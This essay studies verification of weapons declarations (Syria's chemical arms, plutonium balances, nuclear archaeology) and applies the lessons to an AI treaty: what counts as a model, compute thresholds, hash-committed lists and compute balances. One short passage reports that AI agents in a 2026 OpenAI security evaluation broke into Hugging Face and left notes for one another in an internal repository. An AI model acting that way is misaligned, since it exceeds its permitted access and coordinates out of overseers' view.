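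Syria's chemical weapons declaration was far from complete. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a special team to examine it. Reuters' *UN cites concerns over possible gaps in Syria's declared chemical arms* (2014) reported that Syria had amended it four times by that September. One of the plants Syria added that year was for making ricin, a poison from castor beans, according to an expert quoted in Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares More Chemical Facilities*.

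By March 2021 the OPCW and Syria had held 24 rounds of consultations, and Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. The OPCW (2021) reported that its team had got Syria to add a production plant, four research sites, five chemical agents and several thousand large munitions. These are major parts of a weapons programme, and it is hard to see how a government could have forgotten them all. Al-Bab (2025), a blog on Arab politics, quotes a 2016 complaint by the OPCW's director-general that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible".

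The strongest evidence against the declaration was that Syria kept using chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators attributed nine attacks to the Syrian armed forces, and Arias reasoned that a state can use only weapons that it possesses. OPCW laboratories had also kept samples of a sarin ingredient that Syria declared in 2013. When investigators compared these samples with sarin from the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, they found matching impurities and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's stockpile.

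Inspectors had a right to immediate access anywhere in Syria, but the government denied it to the team that identified attackers and to one of the experts examining the declaration. The OPCW reduced its presence, and from 2022 it had no permanent staff in the country. Eleven years after the first declaration, inspectors were confident that it was false but still did not know what was missing.

This changed when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors in and gave them the old government's files. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred to evidence of nerve agent at an undeclared site. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) describes laboratory tests on decaying buried barrels. The first samples contained one chemical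 warfare agent, and later samples contained a second.

According to the same report, Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. Its teams had visited just over 20 places. Inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 disputed issues they had raised since 2014, the same number the OPCW (2025) had reported the previous November. At one place near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared after the government reported the site to the inspectors.

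In May 2026, inspectors searching undeclared sites in coastal and central Syria found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). France told the Security Council that the find had only begun to reveal what Assad had hidden, while Russia accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly.

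Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified in August that they had been destroyed. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In early November an OPCW team found what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The head of a Syrian documentation centre, quoted in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), said the government had handed over about 100,000 documents by then. They cover production, storage and transport, and the roles of individual staff.

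These files are also the declaring state's own records, but officials wrote them to run the programme, not to satisfy inspectors. The old government could invent answers to the OPCW's questions much more easily than it could run a weapons programme without accurate paperwork. Inspectors could read that paperwork only after the government changed, and a treaty cannot bring about such a change.

Syria's military went on using chemical weapons after 2013, so a bomb found in 2026 could have been left off the first list or made later. The difference hardly matters to the people at risk, but it would matter a great deal under a treaty that allowed old items and banned new ones.

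### The United States plutonium balance

All three governments had something to hide. The United States' accounting for the plutonium it made for its own weapons shows how well an owner can do when it is trying to get the figures right.

In 1996 the Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, which listed all the plutonium the government had produced, acquired, used and lost since 1944. The government's production reactors had made about 103 tonnes. The department's material balance came out 2.8 tonnes short, an "inventory difference" of about 2.7% of production. In an update that ran to September 2009, after workers had cleared several old plants, the department put the difference at 2.4 tonnes, or about 2.3%.

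The IAEA assumes a country could make a first bomb with about 8 kg of plutonium, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for about 300 bombs. Nobody seriously thinks anyone stole that much. The department blames poor measurements, plutonium stuck inside equipment, badly measured waste, spills and bookkeeping errors. At Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made plutonium parts for weapons, workers found about 28 kg in the ventilation ducts. In the early years the government was in a hurry to build weapons, and its instruments could not measure plutonium accurately in scrap or sludge.

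In Britain, by contrast, the Ministry of Defence reviewed its plutonium history in 2000 and found about 0.3 tonnes more in stock than its records could explain. The ministry was working from incomplete records of the early years, but an outside inspector might have taken a surplus of that size as a sign of undeclared production.

An honest declaration can therefore contain an unexplained gap, and inspectors who treated every gap as proof of cheating would accuse honest governments. But if they accept a gap of 2% or 3%, a dishonest government can hide that much. This is more serious for larger programmes. For a country that has made 40 kg of plutonium, 3% is just over a kilogram, which is not enough for a bomb, but for the United States it is about three tonnes.

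### Nuclear archaeology

Physicists have looked for ways to estimate past production by measuring the permanent changes it left in the equipment or the waste, without relying on the owner's accounts. Steve Fetter, an American physicist, called this "nuclear archaeology" in a 1993 article.

The best-developed method works on reactors with cores made of graphite, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. All the American production reactors at Hanford had graphite cores, as does the reactor at Yongbyon. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons, so a reactor that has made more plutonium has generally exposed its graphite to more neutrons. Operators replace the fuel many times, but the graphite stays in place for the reactor's whole life.

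Graphite contains tiny impurities, including boron. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and turns into other elements, whereas boron-11 hardly reacts. If *R*₀ is the original ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 and *R* is the ratio in an old sample, then

*R* = *R*₀ × e^(−*σΦ*),

where *σ* is a known constant for how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons and *Φ* is the total exposure, in neutrons per square centimetre. Suppose a sample now has one atom of boron-10 for every eight of boron-11. Half the boron-10 has gone, which works out at an exposure of roughly 1.8 × 10²⁰. The inspector does not need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because the calculation uses only the ratio, and the natural ratio is nearly the same everywhere.

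After a reactor has run for a long time, too little boron-10 remains to measure, so analysts use titanium and other impurities that change more slowly. They drill small samples from many parts of the core and calculate the exposure at each point. They use a computer model of the reactor to convert these figures into the amount of plutonium made in the nearby fuel, then add up the amounts across the whole core to get the lifetime total. American and British researchers tried the method on graphite from a power station at Trawsfynydd in Wales.

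Under good conditions, specialists expect the estimate to be within a few per cent of the true figure, which is about as accurate as the American accounts. Hanford made some 67 tonnes of plutonium, so a 3% error there would be two tonnes. The method could therefore detect a grossly false declaration, but not one that hid enough plutonium for a hundred bombs. At a small reactor like Yongbyon's, the same percentage error would be much less than one bomb's worth.

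Reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite are harder to analyze, since operators can drain and replace the water. Analysts would have to sample steel parts that have stayed in the core. Other researchers have proposed using the isotopes in reprocessing waste to work out how long the fuel was in the reactor and when it came out. The IAEA tried a similar method in North Korea. This method depends on finding all the waste.

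These measurements show only how much plutonium a reactor made, not whether the owner still has it, exploded it in a test or gave it to another country. The graphite also gives only a running total. North Korea restarted its reactor in 2003, so a sample taken today would show the total made before and after the 1992 declaration. To separate the two, inspectors would need reliable information about the later years.

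### What a declarant can rewrite

A government can write a false logbook, tell its engineers what to say and burn the originals. Inspectors can make this harder by comparing many records, as they did in South Africa, but people with a reason to change those records may have handled every one of them. A government can't change the ratio of boron isotopes throughout hundreds of tonnes of graphite to match a false declaration, so its only practical options would be to replace the graphite or keep inspectors away from it.

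This protection works better against forgery than against destruction. North Korea could not alter the isotopes in its fuel rods, but it shuffled the rods, which made them far less useful as evidence. Iraq poured its anthrax into the ground, where enough might survive to identify it but not to show how much there had been. Inspectors usually know when physical evidence has been lost, though. In June 1994, the IAEA knew exactly which question it could no longer answer, whereas a good forgery would have led it to accept a wrong answer.

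Records held by somebody else are harder for a government to destroy or falsify than its own. Iraq could burn its own purchase files, but it had no control over those of the foreign companies that had sold it growth medium. Such records can still be wrong, for example because a supplier broke the law and wants to hide the sale. But a cheating government would have to persuade or deceive every supplier, and it may not remember all of them.

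Physical traces and written records also work best together. Isotopes showed that North Korea had reprocessed fuel more than once, but without reliable operating records nobody could work out how many kilograms of plutonium it had separated. To interpret a graphite sample, analysts need the reactor's design and some knowledge of how it ran, and much of that information comes from the owner. Drafters of an AI treaty would have plenty of written evidence, since computers log nearly everything they do, but whoever controls a computer can usually edit or delete its logs. It is much less clear whether the chips that trained a model keep any physical trace comparable to the one in graphite.

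## What would a declaration of AI models list?

Nobody can say whether a declaration is complete until the treaty defines what counts as one model and which models to list, because the word "model" has no fixed meaning. The 72 kg missing from South Africa's first figure was easier to describe, since a kilogram of uranium means the same thing to everyone.

### What counts as one model

Alder is a hypothetical model with a trillion weights. A company trains it from scratch on 33 trillion fragments of text, which takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and keeps 40 checkpoints from the training run. The company then fine-tunes the finished model, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples. This produces six versions for purposes such as conversation and programming.

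The company also trains three smaller models partly on text that Alder generated. This technique, called distillation, passes on much of a large "teacher" model's ability to a "student" that needs far less computing power to run. Engineers then make two compressed files of each of the six fine-tuned versions and the three students by storing each weight less precisely, and copy these files onto 9,000 servers.

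| What the treaty counts | Number of models |
|---|---|
| The base model only | 1 |
| The students as well | 4 |
| The fine-tuned versions as well | 10 |
| The compressed versions as well | 28 |
| The checkpoints as well | 68 |
| Every identical copy as well | 9,068 |

Depending on the rule for what must be listed, a government could list one model or 68 and truthfully call its declaration complete. The narrowest rule would let the company keep a checkpoint from the last day of training in a safe without declaring it. The broadest rule would make the list out of date within minutes, because servers start up and shut down constantly.

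European regulators have already had to decide what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the EU's AI Act. In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the first and usually biggest stage of training, and whatever the same company does to it afterwards is part of the same model. Alder's checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed files would therefore all count as one model. It is less clear whether the students would be part of it, because the Commission names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends.

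Under the Commission's rough test, a version of Alder modified by another company counts as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to use that much. Retraining a model to ignore its safety rules takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so a dangerous variant could exist without counting as a new model.

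This is a reasonable choice for a regulator that wants one company to be responsible for one product. Inspectors looking for hidden models need more detail, because a party would hide a file, and any of the 68 might serve its purpose. A treaty could require an entry for each training run from scratch, with every distinct weights file from that run listed under it. The Alder family would then have four entries, with 68 files under them. The party would not have to list identical copies separately, but it would have to say where they were. If a model's weights are free to download, giving locations would be pointless, and the party could just mark the model as public.

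### Which models belong on the list

Most proposals for AI treaties use training compute to decide which models matter, but they disagree about the amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The draft would also require approval and monitoring for new training runs above 10²² FLOP.

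Compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it without running the model, and usually before training begins. But it misses capable models made with little compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build one: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. The paper suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ FLOP when it makes many attempts or reasons at length.

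Distillation creates another gap. Suppose one of Alder's students has 70 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion fragments of text, one trillion of them generated by Alder. By the usual rule of thumb, training the student takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating Alder's share of the text takes about two operations per Alder weight for each fragment, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission would count both, for a total of 8.3 × 10²⁴, but it does not require developers to count the computing used to train Alder. The student therefore stays below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, even though Alder's own training took twenty times that threshold.

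Models near a threshold would also cause disputes. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have taken nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Governments care more about what a model can do than about how much compute was used to train it, so a treaty could require direct tests of capability. The AI Act's legal category already covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute only creates a presumption that a model belongs in it. But a test score depends on the tools the model has, how long it may compute and how hard the testers try. A developer who wants a low score can test the model badly or train it to fail. Someone also has to decide which of thousands of models to test, and compute is still a useful first filter.

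Public release is the easiest test to apply, since anyone can see what a company sells. But it would leave out the models that other governments know least about. A test based on use inside the company or government would cover some of these models, but it would miss a finished model in storage, which its owner could start using the next day.

Possession is a better basis for the list than release or use, because a party could not then shorten its declaration by switching a model off. A party would declare every model it held that exceeded a fairly low compute threshold or scored above a set mark on agreed tests, and every model derived from one of these, whether or not anyone was using it. This would make the list longer, and inspectors would need a way to tell which models derive from which.

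### How many models are publicly known

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps the fullest public database of models and their estimated training compute. Its paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. Epoch AI's separate list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33, and the group could not rule out another 22. If the count falls by the same factor from 10²³ to 10²⁴ as from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, about 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP.

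The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Inspectors could examine 30 models one by one, but if the threshold stayed fixed, they would soon have to examine only a sample or hire many more people.

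These figures also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, though R1 was much better at problems that take many steps of reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that some variants it leaves out could be significant in their own right.

Outsiders often can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on. When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI may infer the compute from test scores. The group checked this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated from test scores that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the true figure could easily be below 10²⁵. Across its database, Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate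 to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

Even so, the other parties can use a public database as a minimum to check a declaration against. If a government left out a well-known model made by one of its own companies, they would notice the same day. But a government that wanted to hide something would list all the famous models, and Epoch AI's count excludes any model that nobody has revealed.

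### Models that companies keep to themselves

Developers commonly finish and use a model long before they sell it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Both models were well ahead of anything the company offered to the public at the time, and outsiders learned of them when the company chose to tell them.

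In 2026, a secret, unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's security researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents in a security evaluation began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

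On any given day, including the day a treaty enters into force, some of the strongest models are likely to be usable only inside the companies that developed them. A company may never sell some of these models, for example because a large model is too expensive to run and is worth keeping only to train smaller ones.

### What developers already have to report

Several governments already require or invite developers to report on powerful models, giving those governments some information to start from. None of these arrangements produces an inventory of the models each developer holds.

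The EU comes closest to requiring such a declaration. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded, or will exceed, 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they can notify the Commission before training starts. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

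But the AI Act regulates a market, so its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. The Commission does treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act therefore covers unreleased models that a company plans to sell and some that it uses only in-house. It probably doesn't cover models kept purely for research, and it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

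The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others for purposes other than development or testing. The report covers such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

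California law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain how they protect unreleased weights and to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary might mention an unreleased model, but the law does not require developers to list all their models, so a model in storage could go unmentioned for years.

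*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither duty includes listing the models they hold.

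The US federal government agreed on a voluntary arrangement with leading AI companies in August 2026 but has declined to publish it. Nolan reports that a company can give the government a model that is as close to ready for launch as possible, for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude models with published weights. Because the review takes place before release, it would not cover a model that a company never intends to release.

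An earlier federal order required information closer to what a treaty would require. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, applied to companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected the weights. The requirement applied whether or not a model had been released, but only to developers, so a company that had acquired someone else's weights would not have had to report them. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

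Under all these arrangements, governments depend on developers to self-report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that developers have disclosed all relevant training runs.

### What an entry should contain

A treaty declaration would need more detail than any of these reports. Each entry should contain facts that inspectors can check against evidence from other sources, so that they have a chance of spotting false or missing entries.

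| Field | What inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|
| Developer and present holders | Question both the makers and the possessors |
| Parent and teacher models | Check that every ancestor is also on the list |
| Dates, place and compute of training | Compare the entry with computing records |
| Number of weights and file format | Check that the file has the expected size |
| Hash of each weights file | Recognise the same file later |
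| Locations of copies | Visit them, or seal the storage |
| Status, such as stored, in use, public or deleted | Notice when a model changes status |
| Test scores and test conditions | Repeat the tests |

The field for parent and teacher models could reveal some omissions by itself. If a student model's entry lists a teacher that has no entry, inspectors know that the declaration is incomplete. A party could leave out the teacher's name, but it would then have to explain how a small model became so capable.

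The list should also include models that the party has deleted. Unlike South Africa's dismantled weapons, a deleted model leaves no material behind to declare, but the computing used to train it still appears in the records. If the party left the model off the list, inspectors could not tell whether that computing had trained a deleted model or a hidden one.

### Committing to a secret list

A rival could learn from a complete list how advanced a country's models were and where to try to steal them. Governments might therefore refuse to submit one until they trusted the treaty. They could instead use hashes to commit to the list's contents at the start, and reveal the contents later.

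A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, often of 256 bits. If one weight in a two-terabyte model changes, the hash changes completely. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly recover an unknown file from its hash or make two different files with the same hash. Computing the hash of a frontier model takes minutes or hours on an ordinary server, so an inspector with access to a file can easily check it against the list.

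*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents such a scheme for North Korea, which did not want to give the United States a list of targets before the two sides had an agreement. In the simplest version, North Korea would hash its whole declaration and hand over only the hash. When it later produced the declaration, the United States could hash it and confirm that it had not changed. But North Korea would then have to reveal the whole declaration at once.

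A party can reveal one entry at a time if it arranges the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose the list has four entries, A to D. The party hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, and hashes these two results together. It hands over only the last hash, called the root. To reveal D later, it supplies the text of D, the hash of C and the joint hash of A and B. The inspectors recompute the root and compare it with the one they already have. If the two match, D was on the original list, and the inspectors have learned nothing about the contents of A, B or C. For a list of 1,000 entries, the party would need to supply only ten extra hashes to reveal one entry.

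Each entry also contains two random numbers. The party chooses one and keeps it secret, so that a rival can't guess the contents by hashing every plausible entry and looking for a match. The inspectors supply the other, which proves that the party made the commitment after receiving it. An entry can also have layers, so that the party could first reveal that a model exists and how much compute it took, and disclose its location only just before an inspection. Philippe and colleagues note that inspectors would gain more confidence by choosing entries at random, although the declaring party may prefer to choose the order itself.

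*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. An AI developer might use the same method to prove that every model on a secret list is below some limit.

Once a party has committed to its list, it can't secretly change it, so if inspectors later find an undeclared model, the party can't claim that the sealed declaration included it. Philippe and colleagues built their tree to settle this kind of dispute. They marked 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, about a mile apart, and gave each point its own entry in the tree to record either a site or the absence of one. If the Americans suspected activity at one of these points, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there without revealing any other location. If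 it had not, a special inspection would follow.

An AI treaty could index models by the hashes of their files instead of by map coordinates. There are far too many possible hashes to give each one a place in an ordinary tree, but cryptographers have designed other structures that serve the same purpose. An inspector who found a file could then hash it and demand proof of whether it was on the list. This would work only for exact copies, because compressing a model or changing a single weight gives the file a new hash. A party could therefore disguise a declared model as an unknown one, and inspectors could not tell from the hash alone whether an unlisted file was a new model or an altered version of a declared one.

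A hash also doesn't indicate a model's quality. A party could declare the hash of a file of random numbers and call the file a model, so inspectors would eventually have to run the listed files.

To check that a declaration is complete, the North Korean scheme still depends on inspectors finding undeclared sites. They have a map of the whole country, satellites to watch it and a finite number of places to look, but nobody has a map of all the files in a country. A hash can prove that a listed file existed when the party made its commitment, but not that the party had no other files, because a party can hide a model by leaving its hash out.

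## Can past training be reconstructed from computing records?

Someone must have trained any hidden model, so inspectors who cannot find its file could look for evidence of the training. Nuclear inspectors in South Africa compared the uranium that entered a plant with the uranium that came out. The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare the computation a party's chips could have done with the computation the party declares.

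Baker and colleagues explain why computing is the best ingredient of AI training to count. AI chips are fairly specialised, so inspectors can track them without looking into much unrelated business, and large numbers of them need a lot of space and power. Datasets and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up almost no space. Electricity is harder to hide, but every other industry uses it too.

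### The compute balance

Chipmakers publish a peak speed for each chip, in operations per second. Chips rarely reach it, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Engineers call the fraction they do reach the utilisation. If a party has *N* chips with peak speed *p*, and they run at utilisation *u* for *t* seconds, they perform *N* × *p* × *u* × *t* operations. Let *T* be the declared training, *E* the experiments and *S* the work of serving users. The remainder is

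*R* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t* − (*T* + *E* + *S*).

A party with several kinds of chip would calculate the product for each kind and add the results. If *R* is less than the computing needed to train a model that the treaty covers, the party cannot have trained an undeclared one from scratch on those chips in that period.

Uranium is easier to account for than computing time, because an enrichment plant doesn't destroy any uranium-235 and a gap in its accounts must have a cause. If a computing cluster stands idle for a weekend, the balance will include two days of capacity that nobody used, and an inspector who examines the chips on Monday can't tell whether they were working. Even an honest party will therefore nearly always have some computing time left unaccounted for, and inspectors need to judge whether it was enough to train a model.

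Utilisation is the hardest term to estimate. Baker and colleagues put it between below 1% and about 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. Large training runs commonly reach about 50%. An inspector who wants a safe upper limit has to assume that the party's engineers achieved the highest utilisation anyone could have.

### What 1,000 chips could have trained

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds). Training a model that requires 10²⁶ operations would take them eight years.

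This conclusion holds even if the 40% figure is badly wrong. At 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves, the chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Using eight-bit instead of sixteen-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the peak speed, which raises the limit to about 6 × 10²⁵. If inspectors are sure that a company had access to only 1,000 H100s over the past year, they can rule out a 10²⁶-operation training run in that year without seeing any logs.

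They could not rule out a smaller one. The same chips could train a 10²⁵ model in under ten months, or one of the hypothetical Alder's distilled students in six. The number of chips that would make an owner a possible suspect depends on the treaty's threshold:

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 |

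Treaty proposals set thresholds across this whole range. If the threshold were 10²⁷ operations, counting chips would be enough to show that nearly everyone except the largest companies had too few to train a model above it. At 10²⁴, a chip count would not rule out even a university department with 80 chips.

For the largest companies, even a small percentage error in the records matters, as it did in the American plutonium accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 1% of that capacity would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough to train two models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

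### Which records could feed the balance

Inspectors would have to fill in each term from records that people made for other reasons, mostly to pay bills and keep machines running.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it is likely to last | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chipmaker, server builder, buyer, customs | Usually several years | Compare sellers' and buyers' records, then count the chips |
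| Cloud bills | Cloud company and customer | Usually several years | Compare both sides with published accounts |
| Electricity use | Utility and data centre operator | Bills for years, detailed readings often for less | Satellite images of cooling and power equipment |
| Job scheduler logs | Whoever runs the cluster | Until an administrator deletes them | Compare with bills and power use |
| Training logs | Developer, sometimes an outside logging service | As long as the developer likes | Re-run part of the training |
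| Checkpoints | Developer or its storage provider | As long as the developer likes | Re-run the training between two of them |

Tax law usually requires companies to keep invoices for several years, and American export rules require exporters to keep records for five. But few rules, if any, require a company to keep scheduler logs or checkpoints. Records of service to users may disappear fastest, because they contain private conversations. Baker and colleagues note that some prominent AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored.

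The records need not go back very far, unlike in South Africa, where inspectors had to cover fifteen years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a company's capacity has always grown at that rate, three-quarters of all the computing it has ever done took place in the past year, and about 94% in the past two.

Purchases and cloud bills are the best of these records because at least two organisations hold them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. To understate its capacity, a developer would need its cloud companies to falsify their bills too, and the chipmaker's sales figures would still show that the chips existed. This protection is weaker if all the companies are in the same country, because one government could order them to falsify their records consistently.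 It also depends on sales being recorded, which smugglers avoid.

Published financial accounts provide another check. In October 2026, Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing showed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A company has strong legal reasons not to misstate such a figure to investors. For 2025, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports, which put Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving users. But totals like these are evidence only of how much computing a company paid for. They don't show how many models the company trained, and investors have little reason to ask for that information.

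A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it could have run. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the number of chips. Electricity use is much weaker evidence of how much work the chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing an operator could fit under a given power reading. In the worst case, the reading could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6% of that capacity. The calculation assumed a perfect meter and used only the total energy over the period. An old electricity bill would be less useful still, because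 its total includes cooling and lighting.

A job scheduler assigns chips to tasks, and its log is the closest equivalent to the daily operating records of South Africa's Y-plant. The log lists who ran each job, when, and on how many chips. An inspector would want an explanation for any job that held 30,000 chips for three months. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, can keep this history indefinitely unless an administrator sets it to delete old entries. Long runs also produce repair tickets for broken chips and staff disputes over who gets which machines.

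Computer logs are far easier to forge than the Y-plant's handwritten ones. A program could generate a year of consistent scheduler logs, training logs and repair tickets, perhaps in an afternoon, and inspectors would have no paper or ink to test. Records outside the party's control, such as a foreign chipmaker's invoices, would still limit what the party could invent, but they mostly cover capacity, the first half of the balance. For the second half, what the chips were doing, inspectors would depend largely on the party's own files.

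### How well outsiders can estimate capacity

Even a company's total computing capacity is uncertain without access to its sites. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. About 32,000 H100s can train a 10²⁶ model in three months at 40% utilisation, so the difference between the two ends of that range is enough to train 29 such models at once. The range for Google DeepMind is even wider, from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and other uses.

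A national balance would be harder to draw up than a company's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but the number running depends on the assumed installation time. It would be 16 million if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

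Inspectors on site could do much better, since they could count chips and check serial numbers. Baker (2023) calculated in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an earlier study by the RAND report's lead author, that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. Inspectors would still need the invoices to trace chips that the party had sold, moved or scrapped before the visit, or chips it had rented abroad, because a count on the day would not include them.

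They would also have to decide whose account each chip belongs in. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks that including this work might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. The work probably doesn't appear in OpenAI's cloud bills. If each company assumed the other had declared it, many chips running frontier models would be missing from both accounts.

### OpenAI's computing in 2024

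Outsiders know more about OpenAI's computing in 2024 than about most developers' in any year. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the period was two years and so counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024. Together with training, that makes about $5 billion for research and development (R&D). The documents date from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter.

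The largest model in the period was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the cost of its final training run, the one that produced the released model, from three quantities:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

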